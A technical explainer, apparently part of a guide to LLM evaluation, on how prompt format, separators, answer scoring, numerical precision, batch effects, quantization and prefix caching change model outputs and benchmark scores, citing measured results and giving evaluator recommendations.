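Developers can also address the problem in training by randomly splitting tokens so that the model learns what is inside them, as *SuperBPE* (2025) notes. DeepSeek did this with some punctuation tokens for its V3 model but did not publish a test of how much it helped. English may need such remedies if the multi-word tokens that *SuperBPE* proposes become common.

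### Early measurements of format sensitivity

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar that generates many prompt formats with the same meaning. Each prompt consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. The grammar treats formats as equivalent if they differ only in their separators, joining string, capitalization and numbering style, so "(A)" can become "[I]" but the words stay the same.

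Their program, FormatSpread, estimates the difference between the best and worst of these formats:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

where $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on the dataset $D$ in format $p_i$. Running every format on every question would cost too much. FormatSpread therefore tries formats on small batches and spends more of its budget on the promising ones, first to find the best format and then the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, it came within 1 point of the true spread, while an equal split of the budget came within 4.

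Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 classification tasks, with ten random formats per task. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 points, and on several tasks the spread was over 70. In one case, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

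The format also affected which model scored higher. When Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time.

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made larger changes. They wrote the same instructions, examples and questions as plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, and tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results for three of the models on two of the benchmarks were:

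| Model | MMLU, best | MMLU, worst | HumanEval, best | HumanEval, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.7% (JSON) | 50.0% (Markdown) | 59.8% (JSON) | 40.2% (plain text) |
| GPT-4 32k | 81.3% (Markdown) | 77.8% (JSON) | 76.2% (plain text) | 22.0% (JSON) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% (Markdown) | 73.9% (JSON) | 86.6% (Markdown) | 82.9% (plain text) |

On MMLU, the best format for GPT-3.5 was the worst for GPT-4, so standardising on either format would have favoured one model. He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust, and GPT-4's answers did agree more often across formats. But the largest drop in their results was 54 points, for GPT-4 on HumanEval.

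### One character between examples

Many tests put a few solved questions in the prompt before the real one. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign, on four instruction-tuned models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The spreads, in percentage points, were large on MMLU and uneven elsewhere:

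| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The larger Llama had a somewhat smaller spread than the smaller one on two of the three benchmarks. Su and colleagues conclude that scale does not help, but that is true only of the third, CommonsenseQA.

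They also conclude that a suitable separator can put any model in the lead, but Llama-3.1-8B never came first among the three smaller models in their full MMLU results. Qwen came first with 25 of the separators and Gemma with the other five, including the line break.

GPT-4o had an even larger MMLU spread of 45.6 points, mostly because of a few characters. It scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the separators, but 61% with the exclamation mark, 49% with the colon and 33% with the question mark. The harness's search pattern did not work for this model, so Su and colleagues used their own to extract the letter from written replies. Some of the low scores may therefore be extraction failures.

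To study what happens inside a model, Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look up a key in the prompt and return its value. Its accuracy ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the separator. They then removed parts of the input to measure how strongly each key influenced the output. The correct key's influence score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. They infer that a good separator steers the model's attention to the relevant example, although this evidence comes from one model, one artificial task and two separators. Training may partly explain the effect, since line breaks were by far the most frequent of the separators they counted in one open instruction-tuning dataset.

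Naming the separator in the prompt was the most effective remedy. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. A higher average does not always come with a smaller spread, although Su and colleagues call the improvement greater robustness. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B's spread fell from 40 points to 18, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 29 to 46. Line breaks and exclamation marks generally worked well as separators, though the exclamation mark was among the worst for GPT-4o.

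The low scores are a reason to be cautious about the whole study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored at most 52% on MMLU, whereas *Mind the Gap* measured 67 to 69% for the same model without any examples. Su and colleagues were not trying to maximize scores, and their published settings use an empty answer delimiter, which puts the answer letter right after the colon. This unusual layout may have made the separator matter more than it would in an ordinary test.

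They also tried fine-tuning as a remedy, and the results suggest that large spreads are not inevitable. After they trained the small Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instruction data, its MMLU scores stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% across all 30 separators. Training with varied separators brought no further benefit. They give no scores from before the training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

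### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Recent measurements suggest that some strong models are now fairly stable across data formats, but size alone does not guarantee this. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) gave agents information in YAML, Markdown, JSON and a format called TOON. Averaged over all the models, the format made no significant difference. Accuracy varied between formats by 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, but by 9.8 to 20.1 for the open models. Among the commercial models, only the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 varied as much, at 12.2 points.

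In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four older models with five sets of formatting instructions on seven question-answering tasks. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, had the lowest average spread, at 2.4 points, but the smallest, Mistral-7B, had a lower spread (22 points) than Gemma-2-9B (55) and Phi-4 (76).

A recent model can still fail badly with a particular prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that on one legal classification task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples. "Yes" was correct for only about half of the questions. With a simpler prompt and no examples, the model answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 143 of 154 questions right. The prompts differed in content as well as format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting.

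Reasoning before answering seems to make the placement of the space matter less, though there is little direct evidence. When *Mind the Gap* had Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step first, the gap between the two placements fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant. By the time the model gives the answer letter, it has usually written out its conclusion, and the letter follows from that.

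### How much of the effect comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates that varied in wording and format. First they used conventional scoring, such as letter probabilities and answer-matching rules. Then they let the models write freely and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer matched the key.

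For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation between templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional rules already recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were equally consistent under both methods.

Mehta's results support this argument. When the prompt asked for plain JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the marks that open a Markdown code block. The scorer could parse only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which probably cut off many answers when the format asked for reasoning first.

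Better scoring stabilises the average more than it stabilises individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the twelve templates changed whether the answer was correct, and on GPQA-Diamond the figure was 48%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern with paraphrased prompts. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples, and few wordings were consistently best or worst.

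Whether an answer that the scorer cannot parse is a scoring artefact also depends on how the model will be used. A person can easily read JSON inside a code block, but a program that expects plain JSON may crash. An evaluator testing a model for that program should count the reply as a failure.

### Reporting a spread

The first step is to choose a fixed answer delimiter and check how it tokenizes. The evaluator can tokenize the prompt and the answer separately, then tokenize them joined together. If the token IDs differ, a token crosses the boundary, and the evaluator should move characters from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer until the IDs match. For example, "Answer: " and "A" would become "Answer:" and " A".

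Sclar and colleagues accept that testing one format may be enough if the deployed application always uses it. Comparing models requires several formats. The evaluator should choose them before seeing any scores, preferably at random from layouts that an ordinary user might write, and give every model the same formats and questions. The evaluator should also report the number of formats, because adding more can only widen the spread of scores. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Mehta recommends also reporting the share of answers that the scorer could read. If the model samples its replies at random, repeating one format a few times shows how much of the spread is noise.

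In an invented example, an evaluator tests two models in five formats:

| Format | Model X | Model Y | Y minus X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colon, line breaks | 71.0% | 73.0% | +2.0 |
| Colon, vertical bars | 74.0% | 71.5% | −2.5 |
| Dash, line breaks | 68.5% | 72.0% | +3.5 |
| Capitals, line breaks | 72.5% | 73.5% | +1.0 |
| Numbered options | 70.0% | 71.0% | +1.0 |
| Average | 71.2% | 72.2% | +1.0 |

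Model Y leads by 1 point on average, but X's scores range over 5.5 points and Y's over 2.5. An evaluator who used only the second format would find X ahead by 2.5 points, and one who used only the third would find Y ahead by 3.5. The five differences have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the standard error of their average is about 1 point, as large as the lead. The evaluator should report 71.2% for X (range 68.5 to 74.0) and 72.2% for Y (range 71.0 to 73.5), and should not name a winner.

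## Choosing numerical precision and controlling batch effects

Two engines can receive identical token IDs and still compute slightly different logits, because they round their arithmetic and may add the same numbers in a different order. If the top two tokens nearly tie, such a difference can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the reply. A higher-precision number format makes the differences smaller, and a fixed order of addition removes them. Both remedies take extra time or memory, so an evaluator needs to know how much the differences matter.

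### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores a floating-point number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of the additions therefore changes the total:

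$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258$$

Real engines usually avoid errors this large by keeping the running total in FP32, which has 24 significant binary digits, and rounding to BF16 at the end. Both orders would then give 258. But FP32 also rounds, so changing the order can still change the total slightly. If two FP32 totals fall on either side of a BF16 rounding boundary, the final rounding turns that tiny difference into a full BF16 step. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that two programs that both return BF16 results can also disagree because one rounds an intermediate value to BF16 and the other keeps it in FP32.

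### How batch size changes the order

Thinking Machines argues that thread timing, a common explanation for varying outputs, is not the cause in language models. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models, works on many parts of a sum at once, and if it adds them in the order they finish, the order is unpredictable. According to Thinking Machines, computing the logits does not require that kind of addition. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The results for a single row differed, however, when it was multiplied by a matrix alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows.

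The difference comes from how kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, divide the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the example of summing a row of four numbers, $a$ to $d$, on a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it to keep both cores busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch has four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the kernel computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. For 256, 1, 1 and 1 in BF16, the first order gives 258 and the second gives 256, while the exact total is 259.

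A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the rest of the batch. Thinking Machines found that three operations need changes to make them batch-invariant.

The simplest of these operations is normalization, which rescales each token's vector and needs the sum of the squares of its entries. A kernel normally gives each vector to one core. When there are fewer vectors than cores, a fast kernel splits the vectors to keep every core busy, which changes the order in which the squares are added. A batch-invariant kernel can leave some cores idle instead. This adds little time because small batches finish quickly anyway.

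Matrix multiplication takes more of the running time. A kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile to compute. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to fill a large GPU, so the kernel may also split each sum between cores. For small batches, it may switch to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines used one configuration for all batch sizes and lost about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger loss, with Thinking Machines' kernel running 63% slower on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues recorded slowdowns of up to 36 times for multiplications with very long sums.

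In attention, the sum runs over the earlier tokens in the conversation. During decode, each request adds only one new token, which gives the GPU little to do in parallel, so the kernel splits the stored keys and values into pieces. Typically it uses as many pieces as it takes to fill the GPU and divides the tokens evenly among them. With 1,000 stored tokens and four pieces, each piece has 250. Thinking Machines instead fixed the piece size at, for example, 256 tokens, which gives three full pieces and one of 232 regardless of load. The order of the sum must also stay the same whether the keys and values are cached or freshly computed.

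With batch-invariant versions of all three operations, the 1,000 greedy replies about Richard Feynman were identical. The default kernels had produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with the smaller Qwen3-8B. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's defaults, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel.

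Outputs can vary between runs even when a request is the only one in its batch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, repeatedly sent the same prompt to Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU, with no other requests in the batch, and got different outputs. At the 280th decoding step, a logit changed between runs from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest possible change in BF16 at that magnitude, which reversed the order of two tokens. The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. An evaluator can check for this by repeating one request on an idle server before looking for batch effects.

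### How much answers and scores vary

Batch effects often change the text of a reply but rarely its final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the 1,319 GSM8K problems through SGLang's default mode with 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of 790 replies changed with the load, but the answer changed for only 33 problems, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, 484 texts and 16 answers changed. Batch effects can also change tool calls. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests from BFCL and found two for which a different batch changed the model's tool call.

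The variation is much larger on short tests with long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, 12 in all. The number of GPUs can matter because a model spread over several of them has to combine their partial sums. For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points:

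| Test and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME 2024, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME 2024, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

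Yuan and colleagues summarise the top-left value as a variation in accuracy of up to 9%. It is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If the model had a 50% chance of getting each problem right, independently in every run, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

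Their other headline figure, a difference in output length of up to 9,000 tokens, is also a standard deviation, averaged over the AIME problems. It applies to the two reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens. The two ordinary models' outputs varied in length by about 120 to 210 tokens. A single greedy run is therefore weak evidence that a method makes a model's reasoning shorter.

FP32 nearly eliminated these differences. On MATH500, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's replies differed between setups under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32. FP16 usually helped, but not always, as the table shows. Because FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged, and the model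 used 34% less memory than with full FP32.

### Reproducing a reply on another GPU

LayerCast makes differences between GPUs small but does not remove them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same software on three generations of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). NVIDIA's library uses different matrix kernels for each. The GPUs also do most of their matrix arithmetic on tensor cores, special units whose internal rounding is undocumented and varies between generations.

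Cooper and colleagues' alternative, ReproFuse, avoids the tensor cores. It reads the BF16 weights, converts them to FP32 inside the kernel and multiplies them on the GPU's ordinary cores, which follow a published arithmetic standard exactly. The order of addition depends only on the shapes of the matrices. ReproFuse also skips autotuning, in which software times several kernel settings on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same tuning search on all three GPUs, the chosen setting was the same for only three of nine matrix shapes.

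They then tested three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. With ordinary BF16, 31 to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less, and ReproFuse reduced it to zero in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. In the twelfth, one GSM8K problem diverged because of an H100 attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, which writes out and rereads an FP32 copy of the weights for each step.

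Their measurements also make it possible to estimate how often replies will diverge. A token can flip only if the noise in the gap between the top two logits is larger than the gap itself, and it flips only if the noise has the right sign. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of small gaps is roughly proportional to their size: the probability of a gap below $x$ is about $\rho x$, where $\rho$ is between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If $\Delta$ is the size of the noise and $L$ is the length of the reply in tokens, then

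$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\Delta, \qquad P(\text{reply diverges}) \approx 1-(1-p)^L$$

The median noise between GPUs was 0.063 in BF16. With $\rho = 0.1$, each token has about a 0.3% chance of flipping, so a 300-token reply has a 61% chance of diverging and a 10,000-token reply almost certainly will. With LayerCast, the median noise between the A100 and L40S was 0.000018, which lowers the chance of diverging to 0.03% for the 300-token reply and 0.9% for the 10,000-token reply. Making the precision ten times finer cuts the number of flips to about a tenth, but no finite precision guarantees that there will be none.

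Cooper and colleagues also traced some apparent divergence between GPUs to the prompt rather than arithmetic. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days gave the model different tokens. This produced up to 37.6% apparent divergence in runs that would otherwise have matched. They held the date constant for all their reported results.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

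vLLM and SGLang now both have a mode based on batch-invariant kernels. In vLLM, setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1 turns it on. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It supports recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the tested models include versions of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and gpt-oss. In SGLang, `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns the mode on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says that the mode works with several attention kernels, though one of the most common, FlashInfer, does not support prefix caching in this mode.

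Both also support reproducible sampling above temperature zero by using a seed for each request's random draws. SGLang's default seed is 42. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded replies changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule. The replies stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature alone, so an evaluator should avoid mixing sampling methods on one server.

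The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. When SGLang's deterministic mode appeared, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for Qwen3-8B on one GPU and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs, often under heavy traffic. With deterministic inference turned on, each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as the default in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. Some of the largest gaps came from overloaded runs in which the queue kept growing. In the two lighter GSM8K runs, which are closer to an ordinary evaluation, SGLang's deterministic mode took roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as long per token as the default.

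Several research systems try to reduce this overhead. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them. Suppose the first token is known to be reproducible and the fast kernels add three more. A verifier runs all four through the model in one pass, always with the same number of tokens, so that the order of addition is fixed. If its output matches the first new token but not the second, LLM-42 keeps the first, replaces the second with the verifier's token and discards the third. It also overwrites the stored keys and values with the verifier's, since the old ones could make later tokens diverge. The user sees only verified tokens.

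LLM-42 lets users turn on determinism for individual requests. In one test, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible reply, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed them all, cutting the total to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 produced 911. Even when every request needed a reproducible reply, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens.

Most kernels give a request the same result as long as the batch has the same shape. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, uses this by processing each prompt alone, then padding every decode batch to a fixed size. A decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. BlockLock also fixes the shape during prefill, so several prompts can still share a pass. Its faster version added less than 1% to the latency of ordinary batching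 in PyTorch, but it guarantees the same result only for one chosen batch size.

Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. Results vary when the engine uses the batch to choose a kernel or its settings. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch affects these choices and holds them constant. Its time per token is 1.04 to 1.17 times the default, but the values have to suit the traffic. In one case, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on long documents. Xin and colleagues also moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, where its latency was at least 15% higher than Detent's even when only 2% of requests were deterministic.

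All these guarantees apply only to a particular combination of GPU type, software version and number of GPUs. An upgrade can change every reply, but the new replies are then reproducible on the upgraded setup.

### What quantization changes

Batch effects vary with traffic, but quantization permanently changes the weights by storing them in fewer bits, typically eight or four instead of 16. A common method divides the weights into groups and gives each group a scale. For example, if a group contains 0.70, −0.31 and 0.04 and the scale is 0.1, a four-bit version can store the whole numbers 7, −3 and 0. The engine multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.7, −0.3 and 0. Four-bit weights take about a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights, plus a little for the scales, and the engine can read them faster.

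Quantizing a model's weights introduces the same rounding errors in every run, so the quantized model is in effect a slightly different model, and averaging repeated runs does not remove the errors. Some engines also quantize intermediate values. Xin and colleagues warn that if one scale covers the whole batch, a large value in one request changes how the engine rounds the values in all the other requests, so batch-invariant kernels alone would not make the replies reproducible.

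Good quantization usually has little effect on average accuracy. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five models at several precisions, from FP32 down to a four-bit format, and found no drop larger than 3.1 points. But an unchanged average can hide many changed answers. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions before and after quantization:

| Before | After | Questions |
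|---|---|---:|
| Right | Right | 690 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 160 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 30 |

Accuracy is 75% both times. The flip rate, which *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) defines as the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, is 12%. Accuracy stays the same because equal numbers of answers change in each direction. The disagreement rate, which also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, is 15%. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a change between wrong answers from LLaDA, a model that generates text by diffusion. Asked which trait a boy had most likely inherited, LLaDA chose his intelligence in BF16 and the scar on his cheek in an eight-bit format. The correct answer was his height, so the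 change didn't affect accuracy.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that the two kinds of flip roughly balance in practice, even though a model with 75% accuracy has three times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. This happens because models usually have a larger top-two margin when they are right, so quantization changes a smaller share of the right answers. In the example, 8% of right answers become wrong and 24% of wrong answers become right.

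The balance is not guaranteed, especially at very low precision. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) compared versions of models from eight bits down to two by checking whether they answered the same questions correctly. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), that study found that behaviour diverged at moderate quantization even where accuracy looked intact. Someone choosing a quantized version should therefore compare its answers with the original's question by question. A quantized file may also be broken, which is a separate problem.

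### Mismatch between training and sampling

Small numerical differences can do more damage in reinforcement learning. There, the model writes many answers through an inference engine such as vLLM, and a program scores them. Separate training software then recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Many of these methods assume that the same model wrote the answers and is being trained. If the inference engine and the training software do their arithmetic differently, the probabilities differ even though the weights are identical.

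Xin and colleagues measured this over 100 training steps of Llama-3.1-8B. With standard software, the two probabilities matched exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, depending on the step. In another experiment, they trained a small reasoning model with a recipe known to be unstable in BF16. Its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When both programs used Detent's kernels and settings, the probabilities matched exactly and the reward rose to 0.843.

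Thinking Machines also saw the reward collapse in an uncorrected run. Training stayed stable with either exact matching or importance weighting, which adjusts the influence of each answer according to how far the two probabilities differ. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes variants of this weighting that limit extreme weights. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, it also describes a method in which the trainer reuses the inference engine's choice of parts. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends using FP16 in both programs because it is eight times as precise as BF16 and absorbs many of the small differences.

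Exact matching is becoming easier to set up. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source run that matched vLLM with the training program TorchTitan. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) does the same with Megatron, another training program.

### When to pay for determinism

Determinism is worth its drawbacks when a single changed reply matters. A developer who compares outputs before and after a code change needs to know that any difference came from that change. An auditor may have to reproduce a particular answer. For debugging and reinforcement learning, the exact probabilities matter as well as the text.

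Being repeatable does not make a deterministic score a better estimate of the model's ability. The score is one of those the default engine might have produced, and repeating the run gives no information about the others. If the deployed service runs in the default mode, the score also comes from a setup that users will not have. In Xin and colleagues' GSM8K test, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6% in deterministic mode, just below its three scores in default mode.

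For estimating accuracy, several sampled runs are usually a better use of compute than FP32. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average accuracy and length of those runs with error bars, and using FP32 if there will be only one greedy run. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 in BF16, using six hardware setups. When they averaged 16 sampled runs per setup, the standard deviation of average accuracy between setups was 1.7 points. With 64 runs per setup, it was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so FP32 no longer had an advantage.

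At the 34% slowdown that LMSYS reported, three deterministic runs take about as long as four ordinary ones. Repeated runs do not reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 questions, so once the averages are stable, the remaining compute is better used on a larger test.

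## Deciding whether to reuse cached computation

Batch effects make a reply depend on the requests that run alongside it. Prefix caching can also make it depend on earlier requests, because the engine reuses their stored keys and values when a new prompt begins with the same tokens. This reuse saves a lot of time. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) found that Qwen3-4B on an Apple M1 Pro chip took 14.7 seconds to process a 3,774-token document, but 0.3 seconds for a step that continued from the stored version. Agents benefit most because they resend the whole conversation at every step. Most engines turn prefix caching on by default, so an evaluator who hasn't considered it is probably using it.

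### How an engine finds a reusable prefix

vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks of consecutive tokens. As vLLM's *prefix caching* explains, it labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it. Because each hash includes the previous one, two blocks should match only if everything before them matches too. vLLM stores only full blocks.

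Suppose a block holds 16 tokens and an earlier prompt had 50. The engine can keep three full blocks, or 48 tokens. If a new prompt shares the first 40 tokens, the engine can reuse two blocks and must compute everything after token 32. If the new prompt differs in its fifth token, the engine can reuse nothing. So a chat template that puts the date near the start of the prompt, as Llama 3.2's does, makes most stored blocks useless the next day.

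The tokens alone do not always identify a block. A LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task, changes the keys and values for the same text. Two different pictures may also be represented by the same placeholder tokens in a prompt. vLLM therefore includes the adapter's ID and a hash of the picture in the block's label. Operators can add a "salt", an extra value that keeps one customer's blocks separate from another's.

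### Why reuse is exact in theory but not in practice

In the language models discussed here, the computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a prompt begins "How many minutes are there in three hours?", the key and value for "minutes" depend only on the first three words, so a stored copy should be as good as a new one for any prompt that starts with those words. Zhang adds that the engine has to number the new tokens from where the stored ones end and let them attend to the whole stored prefix. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch" and states that it does not change the model's outputs.

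That would be true if computers did exact arithmetic. Thinking Machines gives an example of how reuse changes the rounding. An attention kernel adds up its result in pieces of, say, 32 tokens. The cache already holds 80 tokens and the new request adds 48. Some kernels process the stored and new tokens separately, which divides the sum differently from a kernel that processes all 128 together:

| How the kernel treats the tokens | Tokens in each piece | Pieces |
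|---|---|---:|
| 80 stored, then 48 new | 1–32, 33–64, 65–80, 81–112, 113–128 | 5 |
| 128 together | 1–32, 33–64, 65–96, 97–128 | 4 |

Tokens 65 to 96 are one piece in the second row but are split between two pieces in the first, so the kernel adds and rounds the same numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines fixes this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the 128 tokens always have the same layout.

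Reuse can affect matrix multiplication as well as attention, because the engine runs 48 tokens through the model instead of 128 and may use different kernels for the smaller number. In a conversation, the cache also holds keys and values that the engine computed one token at a time while generating the model's earlier replies. Without reuse, the engine would recompute them in one large pass.

### Cached and cache-free generation

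An engine also uses the KV cache within a single reply. In *The Illusion of Equivalence* (April 2026), Chodavarapu and Xu compared this ordinary method with recomputing the entire text at every step. They ran Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B in FP16 on 700 GSM8K problems, with five random seeds and three decoding methods, including greedy decoding. This gave 31,500 pairs of replies of up to 128 tokens.

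Their first experiment compared the replies. Every pair diverged, and the cached version got more answers right in eight of the nine combinations of model and decoding method. They then measured the distance between the two runs' internal vectors at each layer. After the first layer, the distance grew about 100-fold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Mistral, but stayed roughly level in Gemma.

In the third experiment, Chodavarapu and Xu tested the cause by repeating the comparison in FP32, with 600 problems per model and 32 tokens per reply. No token differed between the cached and cache-free runs. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from about 0.11 in FP16 to 0.000000025. In the fourth experiment, they found that replies that diverged early had slightly higher KL divergence than those that diverged late. They attribute both the early divergence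 and the higher KL divergence to small margins between the top two candidate tokens. Finally, they copied internal vectors from the cached run into the cache-free one. This did not bring the outputs closer, so they inferred by elimination that the difference lay in the stored keys and values.

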